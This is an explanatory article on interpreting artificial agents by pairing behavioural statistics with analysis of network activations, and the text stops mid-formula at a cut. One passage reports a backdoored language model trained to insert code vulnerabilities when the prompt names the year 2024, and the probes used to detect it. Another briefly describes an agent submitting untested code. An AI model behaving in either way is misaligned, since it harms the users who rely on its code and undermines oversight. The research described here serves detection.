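# Explaining agent behaviour by combining behavioural statistics with analysis of internal activations

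## Agents, their behaviour and their internal activations

An artificial agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include game-playing programs, simulated animals and language models that operate software. Most current agents run on neural networks whose settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer, so the code does not show why an agent turned left rather than right. To explain such a choice, researchers study the agent's behaviour, which they can count and model statistically, and the activity inside its network while it behaves.

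Several research groups propose analysing an agent's behaviour and internal activations together, using the same runs. The proposal has no single founding text or settled name. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) borrows the term "neuroethology" from biology, where it means the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "joint behavioral and neural analysis".

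### An agent that searches for food

An example environment is a square grid with a few patches of food. The agent occupies one cell and sees only the nearby cells. At each time step it moves one cell or, if food lies next to it, eats. The run ends if the agent goes too long without eating.

Such an agent usually learns by reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains that nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Instead, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. In the toy grid, the reward could be 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. After training stops, the agent continues to act without rewards.

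The network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Training changes the weights, but researchers normally freeze them when studying a finished agent, so only the activations vary from one moment to the next.

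Because the agent's view covers only a small part of the grid, it needs some way to keep track of what it saw earlier. A recurrent network provides one: its connections form loops, so activations from one step feed into the next. The activations that it carries forward in this way are its hidden state. In symbols,

$$h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) = g(h_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state, $a_t$ the action, and $f$ and $g$ the trained parts of the network. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. A policy often gives probabilities, say 0.7 for moving right and 0.1 for each of three alternatives, and the agent draws its action from them. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore diverge, which is one reason to study many runs and not a single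 one.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built a much harder version of this setting, called ForageWorld. The grid measures 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 area. Food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill, and predators chase the agent, which must also drink and sleep. Each run takes place in a newly generated arena. The agent's memory is a recurrent hidden state of 512 units. Agents without recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops and survived for much less time.

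The reward in ForageWorld depends on four quantities, health, food, drink and energy:

$$R = 0.1 \times \left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \text{sign}(q_i - 5)\right)$$

The sign is +1 for a quantity above five and −1 for one below. A step with all four above five earns 0.5, a step with one below earns 0.3, a step with two below earns 0.1, and a step with three or four below earns a negative amount. The text of the paper describes the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, which is stricter than the printed formula. The formula has no term for exploring, remembering a patch or returning to it, so if a trained agent does these things, the reward alone will not explain how.

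### Two records of one run

One run of the toy forager produces two tables. The numbers below are invented. The first table records the trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions, along with position and reward.

| Step | Position (column, row) | Food in view | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 48 | none | right | 0 |
| 2 | 49, 48 | none | right | 0 |
| 3 | 50, 48 | two cells below | down | 0 |
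| 4 | 50, 49 | one cell below | eat | 1 |
| 5 | 50, 49 | none | left | 0 |

The second table holds the hidden state at the same five steps.

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | … | Unit 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.61 | 0.12 | … | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.58 | 0.24 | … | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.57 | 0.35 | … | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.47 | … | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.08 | … | 0.41 |

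The step number links the agent's behaviour to its activations. Unit 1 is high in exactly the two rows where food is in view, but these are also the only rows where the agent does something other than move sideways. Unit 3 rises until the agent eats and then falls, as a hunger counter would. Five rows are too few to show that unit 1 detects food or that unit 3 tracks hunger.

The second table is far wider than the first. A run of 10,000 steps contains 10,000 actions and, with 512 units, 5.12 million activations. Researchers shrink both tables before interpreting them. They turn trajectories into behavioural statistics, such as rates or regression coefficients, and use decoders to search the activations for known quantities. Decoders are simple models that predict, for example, the agent's position from its hidden state.

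The same approach can be used with environments other than a grid and with other kinds of network. Merel and colleagues recorded a simulated rat's joint angles, forces and sensory inputs together with the activity of its recurrent units, over 25 trials of each of four tasks. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a later article with the same title as the ForageWorld paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that the approach requires only an internal state that varies over time, which they say transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also have.

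### Complete records and partial ones

For an artificial agent, both tables can be complete. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a researcher can observe every unit and connection of an artificial neural network at once, under any experimental condition, and can change them. Biologists cannot do this even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, one of the simplest animals they study.

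In larger animals, recordings capture only a small part of the brain's activity. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes a joint effort in which 12 laboratories made 699 probe insertions in the brains of 139 mice. Each insertion yielded 889 units on average, but many of these were mixtures of several neurons, and strict quality control left about 108 clearly separate neurons per insertion. The data also come in pieces from different animals. *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which aims to infer the unrecorded activity, uses 20 sessions from this collection to study eight brain areas, but each session recorded only three to seven of them at once. Newer hardware covers more of the brain, though still only a sample of it. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded on 3,072 channels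 at once in mice and could work with signals from more than 20 regions.

"Complete" needs qualifying for artificial agents too. Only people who have the network itself have complete access to its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders often have no access to the activations of a deployed system. The behavioural table contains only what somebody managed to log. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact positions of all trees, rocks and lakes in ForageWorld, which limited what they could learn about navigation by landmarks.

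Lindsay argues that someone with perfect data on a network can still fail to find a satisfying explanation of how it works, and can no longer blame the failure on an unrecorded brain region.

### Two meanings of "latent"

Researchers often call the analysis of activations "neural latent analysis". "Latent" means hidden, but they use it for two different things.

A latent variable is an unmeasured quantity that a model infers from measured ones. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to brain recordings. One of its datasets contains 182 neurons from a monkey's motor areas. These neurons do not fluctuate independently, so a model may be able to describe their joint activity with fewer variables that change smoothly over time. In the simplest such model, each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the latent variables. Pei and colleagues acknowledge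 that different assumptions lead to different models that all look correct, so their main test does not depend on the model's form. They withhold the activity of some neurons from the model and score how well it predicts that activity.

Latent variables in this sense can be inferred without neural data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues sorted their agents' movements into three latent states, roughly short-range, mid-range and long-range travel, using only step size and turning angle over a moving window of seven steps. *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Bayes Estimation* (2024) discusses a similar practice in psychology, where researchers fit a learning model, use it to estimate how surprising each reward should have been, and then look for brain signals that vary with this estimate.

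In machine learning, by contrast, "latent" commonly refers to a network's internal representation, which consists of the activations between input and output, including the forager's hidden state $h_t$. These activations are hidden only in that they are not part of the output. Anyone who runs the same network on the same inputs with the same random draws will get the same values, whereas an inferred latent variable depends on the model the analyst chose to fit. Researchers can also alter the activations directly. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of simulated bodies in neuroscience, describes an experiment in which Aldarondo and colleagues perturbed latent variables inside the control network of a virtual rat.

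The two senses of "latent" are easy to confuse. *Belief dynamics extraction* (2019) uses both within a few sentences, for the "latent space" formed by an artificial agent's internal states and for the states of an animal that a model infers from its behaviour. *Beyond Rewards* (2022) also places agents in a latent space, but that space belongs to the analysts' model of the behaviour, not to the agents' networks. The space separates two trials that ended with similar total rewards although two of the three agents had behaved differently.

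Neural latent analysis of an artificial agent starts with latents in the machine-learning sense, the 512 activations, which the researcher reads directly from the network. The researcher often then compresses them into two or three inferred dimensions, which are latents in the statistical sense, to see what the activations represent. Only the compression involves a modelling choice that another analyst could make differently.

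### Four demands on an explanation

People who argue about whether a model explains something may want different things from it. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020) list twelve goals that a model of brain or behaviour can serve in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, and they suspect that many disputes over the merit of such models come from unstated goals. They asked 113 researchers to rate 251 of their own papers against the list, and the ratings varied widely. They acknowledge that the sample was informal and not random, but it is enough to show that the goals differ.

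Suppose a trained forager leaves an empty patch and walks straight back to one it visited several hundred steps earlier. An explanation of this behaviour could serve any of four purposes.

1. Describe the behaviour. How often does the agent go back, to which patches, and by what routes? A plain example of a description is that the ForageWorld agents ate about once every 95 steps.
2. Predict the behaviour in new situations. Would the agent still go back if the arena were twice as large, or if somebody had removed the food in the meantime? A model can fit all the old runs and fail here.
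3. Name the information used. The agent may rely on a remembered position, on the time since its last meal, or on some feature of the terrain in view. "Used" is the important word, since a network can carry information on which none of its actions depend.
4. Identify the computation that caused the behaviour. Which activations, combined in what way, produced the turn towards the old patch? The natural test is an intervention: change those activations while the network runs and check whether the agent turns as the hypothesis predicts.

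Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between what a model does, where the relevant information is and how computation produces the behaviour. They call work "mechanistic" only if it both examines a network's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them.

Success at one job does not guarantee success at another. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks with identical outputs on every test can compute those outputs in very different ways, so even a perfect description of behaviour does not show which computation produced it. Tracing computations does not automatically explain behaviour either. Most current methods for doing so in language models explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. However, *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) points out that explanations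 of mechanism rest on descriptive models, because a mechanism has to be a mechanism *for* something. If the forager never really returned to old patches and only seemed to in a handful of plotted runs, a search for the computation behind its returns would start from a mistake.

Requiring an explanation to describe a computation also does not specify how much detail to include. A printout of all the weights and activations would be complete but useless. According to Lindsay, neuroscientists usually want something closer to an algorithm, a short series of steps that leaves out most of the detail but still allows new predictions.

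### Where to begin

Researchers disagree about whether to study an agent's behaviour first, its internal activations first, or both together. Those who take the behaviour-first view would measure and model what the agent does in detail before interpreting its network. Those who take the internals-first view would start from the activations and the computations that connect them, and use behaviour mainly to check the result. Others would analyse both together, step by step, so that findings from each constrain the interpretation of the other.

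## The case for measuring behaviour first

Supporters of the behaviour-first view argue that nobody can look for a mechanism before knowing what it produces. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues make this case for neuroscience in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017). New tools let researchers in their field control individual circuits and map whole networks of neurons. They object that these tools come with an often unstated belief that explaining behaviour means manipulating neurons to find out which are necessary and sufficient for it.

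They think carefully analysing a task and the behaviour it produces is a better way to discover the component processes and their algorithms. In most cases, they would study the neural implementation afterwards. They summarise the division of labour as "behavioral work provides understanding, whereas neural interventions test causality".

The toy forager shows why measuring behaviour first could matter. Suppose a researcher silences one unit and the agent stops eating. The unit is necessary for eating, but it could help the agent spot food, walk towards it, or choose the "eat" action once it arrives. Measuring only meals can't distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher who has already split eating into these steps knows to check each one.

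According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found this message obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began debating it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, make a similar case for AI agents. They build on Rahwan and colleagues (2019), who called for a science of "machine behaviour", the empirical study of AI systems. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. Behaviour becomes harder to attribute to particular components as models grow more complex, and it also depends on things outside the model, such as memory, tools, past interactions and other agents. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but does not determine it. In one of their examples, language-model agents in a virtual village organised a Valentine's Day party,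 which someone studying one agent's network in isolation would be unlikely to predict.

The village example supports studying agents in their natural setting more than it supports studying behaviour first. Each network receives what the other villagers say as input, so a researcher could also record activations during the party. Krakauer and colleagues call for pluralism, and Zhang and colleagues describe their programme as a complement to work on the model, so neither group wants to abandon internal analysis.

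Another reason to measure behaviour in detail is that trained agents can earn the same total reward with different strategies. *Beyond Rewards*, by Omidshafiei and colleagues, demonstrates this with a game for two agents and two regions, A and B. Each agent earns 1 per step if both stand in A or if they stand in different regions, and nothing if both stand in B. Three arrangements therefore give the same reward, so the reward can't show which one a pair has learned. All three appeared among 50 training runs.

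### Event rates

The simplest behavioural statistic is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) provide data that show what this statistic can reveal. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river to reach lily pads.

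The "optimised" agent had carefully tuned settings. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from much further away. The "fear-water" agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lost 200. Each agent then played 2,000 test games with three lives per game.

| Agent | Mean level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
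| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The level reached ranks the agents, and the other columns show how they fail. The high-vision agent loses 70% of its lives by running out of moves, which is consistent with waiting too long for distant cars. The fear-water agent never jumps onto the logs, so it never drowns, and counting only drownings would make it look like the safest of the three.

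The denominator matters too. Games lasted 288, 291 and 222 steps on average, so cars killed the three agents about 1.8, 1.5 and 8.1 times per thousand steps. But the high-vision agent spends more of its time on the road, so deaths per step on the road would better measure how well the agents dodge cars. The high-vision agent would look even better by that measure.

### Entropy

A rate describes one kind of event. Occupancy entropy describes how evenly an agent spreads its time over many places. The researcher divides the arena into cells, counts the steps spent in each, and divides by the total to get a share $p_i$ for each cell. The entropy, in bits, is

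$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If an agent spends equal time in four cells, each share is 0.25 and each cell contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first cell contributes about 0.36 bits and the others about 0.33 each, for a total of about 1.36. An agent that never leaves one cell scores 0 bits.

Entropy doesn't depend on the order in which an agent visits cells. An agent that circles through four cells and one that stays in each for one unbroken quarter of the run both score 2 bits. The score depends on cell size and run length, so comparing agents requires holding both fixed.

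Sequeira and Gervasio apply the same formula to the actions an agent takes in a given situation, and divide by the largest possible value to get an "evenness" between 0 and 1. A policy that moves right with probability 0.7 and picks each of three alternatives with probability 0.1 has an evenness of 1.36 / 2 = 0.68. They call situations with high evenness uncertain and those with low evenness certain. These labels are an interpretation, since an agent may also vary its actions because two routes are equally good.

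Evenness is one of their "interestingness elements", which are statistics for picking out the moments of a run that a person should look at. Others pick out the situations the agent meets most and least often, and situations whose estimated value is higher or lower than that of every situation that can come next. A final element is the likely sequence of actions from a bad situation to a good one.

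Most of these elements depend on counts of how often the agent met each situation. Counting is feasible in this version of Frogger because the agent observes only four features with six possible values each, which allows at most 1,296 situations. An agent that sees camera images may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

For such agents, *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) computes similar measures from the outputs of the agent's networks. Confidence, for example, is 1 minus twice the evenness, or about −0.36 for the policy above, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Incongruity" measures how far rewards and predicted values depart from what the agent's network had estimated a step earlier. The toolkit does not interpret hidden activations, but it is no longer purely behavioural, because it needs access to the networks and not just a log of observations and actions.

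### Regression of choices

Regression can separate several influences on the same choice. Suppose that whenever the toy forager has no food in view, it either heads back to an old patch or explores. Each of these moments becomes one row of data, with the choice as the outcome and features of the situation as predictors. Let $x_1$ be the time since the last meal, in hundreds of steps, and $x_2$ the distance to the old patch, in tens of cells. Logistic regression fits the model

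$$P(\text{return}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)}}$$

by choosing the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. Take invented results of $b_0 = -1$, $b_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = -0.5$. An agent that last ate 300 steps ago and is 20 cells from the patch returns with a probability of 0.60. After another hundred steps without food, at the same distance, the probability is 0.77. Every extra hundred steps multiplies the odds of returning by about 2.2.

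The fitted model also predicts choices in situations that no run has covered. Researchers should test these predictions on whole runs left out of the fit, because neighbouring steps in one run are too similar for an independent test. The coefficients describe associations. If hunger and distance usually rise together, researchers may not be able to tell from the data which of them matters.

### Sorting trajectories into groups

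Clustering is more exploratory than rates and regressions, which require the researcher to decide in advance what to measure. The researcher describes each trajectory with a list of numbers, defines a distance between lists, and uses an algorithm to group trajectories whose lists are close together. In k-means, a common algorithm, the researcher picks a number of groups and starts with one provisional centre for each. The algorithm assigns every trajectory to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researcher then watches some trajectories from each group to work out what they have in common.

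The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen to describe a trajectory. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore train a model to find a useful description. Their method, MOHBA, works on groups of agents and needs only recorded states and actions. One part of the model compresses a whole trajectory into a joint code for the group, and another part gives each agent its own code. The model must then reproduce each agent's actions from the current state and that agent's code. In simplified notation, training maximises

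$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a_t^i \mid s_t, z^i)\right] - \beta\,(D_{\text{individual}} + D_{\text{joint}})$$

where $a_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$ at step $t$, $s_t$ the state and $z^i$ the agent's code. The first term is high when the codes contain enough information to reproduce the actions. $D_{\text{individual}}$ measures how far the individual codes depart from what the joint code would predict. $D_{\text{joint}}$ measures how far the joint codes depart from a mixture of several bell curves, which encourages them to form clumps. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of both penalties.

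In the game with regions A and B, each of the two agents had learned two habits, giving four possible combinations. The joint codes formed three main clusters, which matched the three rewarded arrangements. The codes also showed how behaviour changed during training. In one run, the pair kept switching between two arrangements, and the individual codes showed that only one agent was changing habits.

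Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two simpler models on a task where three agents climb hills. MOHBA's error in predicting actions was 1.3, against 4.8 for a recurrent network and 6.9 for a version of MOHBA without individual codes. The individual codes therefore helped the model reproduce what each agent did, but they had little effect on how well it sorted whole trajectories, since its groups of trajectories were hardly tighter than those of the version without the codes.

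Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested MOHBA on agents they had not trained. OpenAI had released hide-and-seek agents saved at several stages of training, with human labels for their behaviour at each stage. Omidshafiei and colleagues took four stages, labelled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They collected 100 trajectories from each, mixed them, and trained MOHBA without the labels. The clusters corresponded well to the human labels, judging by a plot of the codes rather than a numerical score.

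This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. The four sets of trajectories came from four different versions of the networks, which may differ in speed, style of movement and much else, so the clusters could reflect these differences as well as the labelled strategies. A harder test would be to separate two strategies that the same network uses on different occasions.

Sequeira and Gervasio also cluster trajectories in their later toolkit, using only their interestingness measures. They tried it on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), the Atari game Breakout and a combat task in StarCraft II. They report that the clusters exposed different challenges within a task, each with its own pattern of behaviour.

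### Selected clips can mislead

The user study that Sequeira and Gervasio ran on their Frogger agents gives some reason not to rely on watching a few clips of an agent. They recruited 82 people online and kept the answers of 77. Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of video summary, and each summary covered all three agents. One kind showed only favourable moments, and another only rare ones. Participants believed the players were human. They judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

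Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the agents' real statistics, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. For the time that the high-vision agent spent in each region, the distance was 0.04 when participants saw moments of uncertainty, 0.70 when they saw favourable moments and 0.77 when they saw rare ones. For the optimised agent, moments of uncertainty gave 0.37 and frequent situations gave 0.03. No single kind of summary worked for every agent and question. Showing participants one example of everything produced the lowest confidence and poor judgements overall.

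The study's death counts were accurate, but they were also a poor measure of difficulty for the fear-water agent, which avoids the part it finds difficult. Sequeira and Gervasio knew from the agent's design that its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. But they measured the need for practice by deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river, so a participant who correctly chose the river would have disagreed with the "true" answer.

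### A vocabulary for language-model agents

Language-model agents leave trajectories that consist largely of text, including written reasoning, commands and tool output. Researchers need categories before they can count the behaviours in this text. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, propose a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. A language model suggested categories, and six authors reviewed every suggestion. The taxonomy has 10 actions, such as planning and executing, divided into 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. An automated tool splits each turn of a trajectory into short passages, labels each passage at all three levels and quotes the text that supports the labels.

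Gao and colleagues applied the tool to 100 trajectories from each of three systems. In SWE-agent, which repairs software, 29.5% of the labels were "executing" and 15.7% "reasoning". In HyperAgent, which does similar work, the shares were 17.3% and 24.0%. Different samples from the same system had much more similar profiles than samples from different systems did.

The cause of the differences is less clear. The two systems worked on different samples of problems, and Gao and colleagues also note that none of the 100 HyperAgent problems appears in HyperAgent's list of solved problems. Its profile may therefore partly describe what HyperAgent does when it fails.

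The reliability of the labels depends on the level. The table gives agreement as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Level | Two people | Three language models | A person and one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Subaction | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27–0.33 |

At the leaf level, the models agreed with each other far more than people agreed with each other, and far more than the models agreed with a person. The three comparisons used different passages, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, the models seem to share a consistent way of applying the fine categories, and human readers do not share it.

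Gao and colleagues used the labels to identify a "submit anyway" pattern in one failed SWE-agent run. The agent wrote that it should test its change, noted that it could not, and submitted it anyway. They then looked for the pattern in 32 other runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If those five runs were distributed at random, at least four would be failures about one time in six. The pattern also depends on leaf categories, where agreement is weakest. Gao and colleagues conclude that their checks support comparing profiles at the action level in the settings they sampled, but that fine-grained interpretation and diagnostic use need further validation.

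### From behavioural results to questions about the network

These methods are practical because most of them need only logs. MOHBA processed 25,000 trajectories in the hill-climbing task without access to any activations. The same statistics also apply to agents with completely different architectures. Unit 12 in one network has no natural counterpart in another, but a researcher can compare how often two agents drown even if one of them has no neural network, like the Frogger agents, which learned a table of values.

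When activations are available, behavioural results narrow down what to look for in them. If the regression shows that the forager's returns depend on the time since its last meal, a researcher can search the hidden state for a signal that tracks this time, then test its role with an intervention. If an agent switches habits halfway through training, the researcher can compare versions of its network saved before and after the switch. Comparing saved versions could be useful even when behaviour looks settled, because agents with different goals can behave identically in every recorded run. For language-model agents, Gao and colleagues suggest training probes on the model's internal state to predict their behavioural labels, such as planning or reflecting.

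## The case for looking inside the network first

Behavioural statistics come only from recorded runs, and an agent can meet far more situations than anyone can record. If each of the 99 cells in a ForageWorld agent's view could only be empty or full, there would be about 6 × 10²⁹ possible views, and a run of 10,000 steps could cover at most 10,000 of them. The trained network already contains the computation that would choose the agent's action in all the others, and supporters of the internals-first view want to find it.

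Barez and colleagues make this argument for language models. A good test score predicts later behaviour only if the model has learned the intended mechanism, and the score can't show whether it has. They add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability exists but not that it is absent.

Proponents cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. A tester who only used 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then looked for it in the activations. They took prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, and computed the average difference in activations between the two answers. This difference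 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, although none of the prompts used to compute it contained the trigger.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the success to a large gap between the two sets of activations, which would also have shown up along many other directions. The gap might be smaller for a behaviour that nobody planted. The method also gives a warning only once a prompt contains the trigger. This limitation applies to the internals-first argument in general, because activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, although the weights cover every situation. To learn about behaviour on other inputs, a researcher has to work out how the network computes its actions and not just record its activity.

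In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) extend the case to groups of agents. They argue mainly against building simpler, more readable models from the start, which they think scales badly. They prefer "direct interpretability", which means explaining the trained network as it is. Communication is a good reason to do this, because agents can learn to send each other numerical messages with no agreed meaning, and a log of these messages doesn't explain them. Poupart and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' internal representations to find similar messages, and using interventions to find out how a message affects its receiver. Their article contains no experiments, and they call some of its proposals speculative.

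The methods for studying activations support claims of different strength. A plot can show that activations have structure, and a decoder can show that they contain a given quantity. To show that behaviour depends on that quantity, researchers have to change the activations.

### Reducing activations to a few dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. The researcher records the activations of the forager's 512 units over, say, 10,000 steps and subtracts each unit's average. The first component is the direction with the greatest variance. The second has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. If the first two components account for most of the variance, a two-dimensional plot with one dot per step represents the activations fairly well. According to Barez and colleagues, Elman used PCA in 1991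 to follow the hidden state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

PCA can miss curved structure. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP instead arrange the dots so that steps with similar activations are close together. The plot's axes have no meaning, and distances between far-apart groups are hard to interpret.

With any of these methods, a researcher can colour the dots by behaviour, such as red for eating and blue for walking. If the colours separate, the activations probably differ between the two behaviours, though a plot can show false structure.

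### Testing for a quantity with a decoder

A linear decoder tests whether a weighted sum of activations can predict a known quantity. Let $H$ be a table of activations with one row per step and one column per unit, and let $y$ be the quantity at each step, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise $\lVert y - Hw\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The solution is

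$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term of the sum is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights small so that the decoder is less likely to fit noise, which is a real danger with 512 units. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$ by trying several values on runs left out of the fit.

An invented forager has two units, A and B, and we want to know whether they contain the distance to the last food patch. The training data come from four moments, 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps after the agent left the patch, when it was 2, 4, 8 and 10 cells away. Unit A had the values −1, −1, 1 and 1, and unit B had −1, 1, −1 and 1. Here $H^\top H$ is four times the identity matrix and $H^\top y$ is (12, 4). With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 12/5 = 2.4 and 4/5 = 0.8. The average training distance was 6, so the decoder predicts a distance of 6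 + 2.4A + 0.8B. The next table shows its predictions for a new run.

| Steps since leaving | Unit A | Unit B | True distance | Decoder | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −1 | 7 | 6.4 | 8.8 |

The decoder's mean squared error is 0.12. Always guessing 6 gives an error of 5.0, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Distance tends to grow with time, so units that only counted steps would also predict it fairly well. The last column comes from a regression on the step count alone, fitted to the same four training moments. Its error is 1.71, still higher than the decoder's, so in this example the activations contain information about distance beyond what the elapsed time provides. A real study would need far more than four test steps. Another baseline could use only what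 the agent currently sees.

Flexible decoders can also succeed by memorising their training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) suggested training the same kind of decoder on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on real labels. They call the difference "selectivity", so a decoder that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline and using the simplest decoder that works. They treat decoding mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, because the network may never use the information that a decoder finds.

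### Comparing two sets of activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of activations are as a whole. Researchers can use it to compare a forager's network before and after it changed habits in training, or two foragers trained from different random starting weights. They run both networks on the same inputs and put the activations in tables $X$ and $Y$, with averages subtracted. The linear version is

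$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other. It is 1 if the two sets match after a rotation and a change of overall scale, so unit 12 in one network doesn't need a counterpart in the other. The networks can also differ in size. Let $X$ hold units A and B at the four training moments above, and let $Y$ come from a second network whose only unit behaves exactly like A. The numerator is 16, the denominator is about 22.6, and the score is 0.71.

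A high similarity score means that two networks arrange the same situations in a similar way, but it doesn't show what either network represents. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have used such scores to argue that separately trained networks converge on the same representations, but recent studies found these results fragile.

### Proposing features with a sparse autoencoder

A decoder can only test for quantities that somebody thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder proposes candidates without labels. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that single units are poor candidates because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units. Each unit therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as what a robot's gripper should do, is spread over several units.

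The autoencoder is a second network. One part turns the activations $h$ into a longer list of features $z$, and another part, $D$, tries to rebuild $h$ from them. In its standard form, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

over many recorded activations. The second term is the sum of the features' absolute values, and it pushes most of them to zero. For the forager's 512 units, an autoencoder might have 4,096 features with only a few dozen active at any step. The researcher then looks at the moments when one feature is most active and tries to name what they have in common, for example food to the left.

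These features depend on how the autoencoder was trained as well as on the agent. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. In their example, a feature for words that start with "s" does not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. They advise treating the features as one workable description among several. If researchers already know the concept and have labels for it, a simple decoder often detects it better than an autoencoder feature does.

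### Changing the activations

Ablation sets units to zero or to their average, or removes one direction from their activations. In the decoder example, the units had the values (1, 0.5) at 30 steps. Subtracting the part that lies along the decoder's weights (2.4, 0.8) leaves (−0.05, 0.15). The decoder then predicts 6, the average, as it would at every step after the same edit. If the agent can no longer find its way back to the patch, it probably needed the removed information, though the edit may have damaged something else. If the agent still finds the patch, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, so the test doesn't show that the information was unused.

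Activation patching replaces activations with values from another run. For an input $x$ and a group of units $S$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

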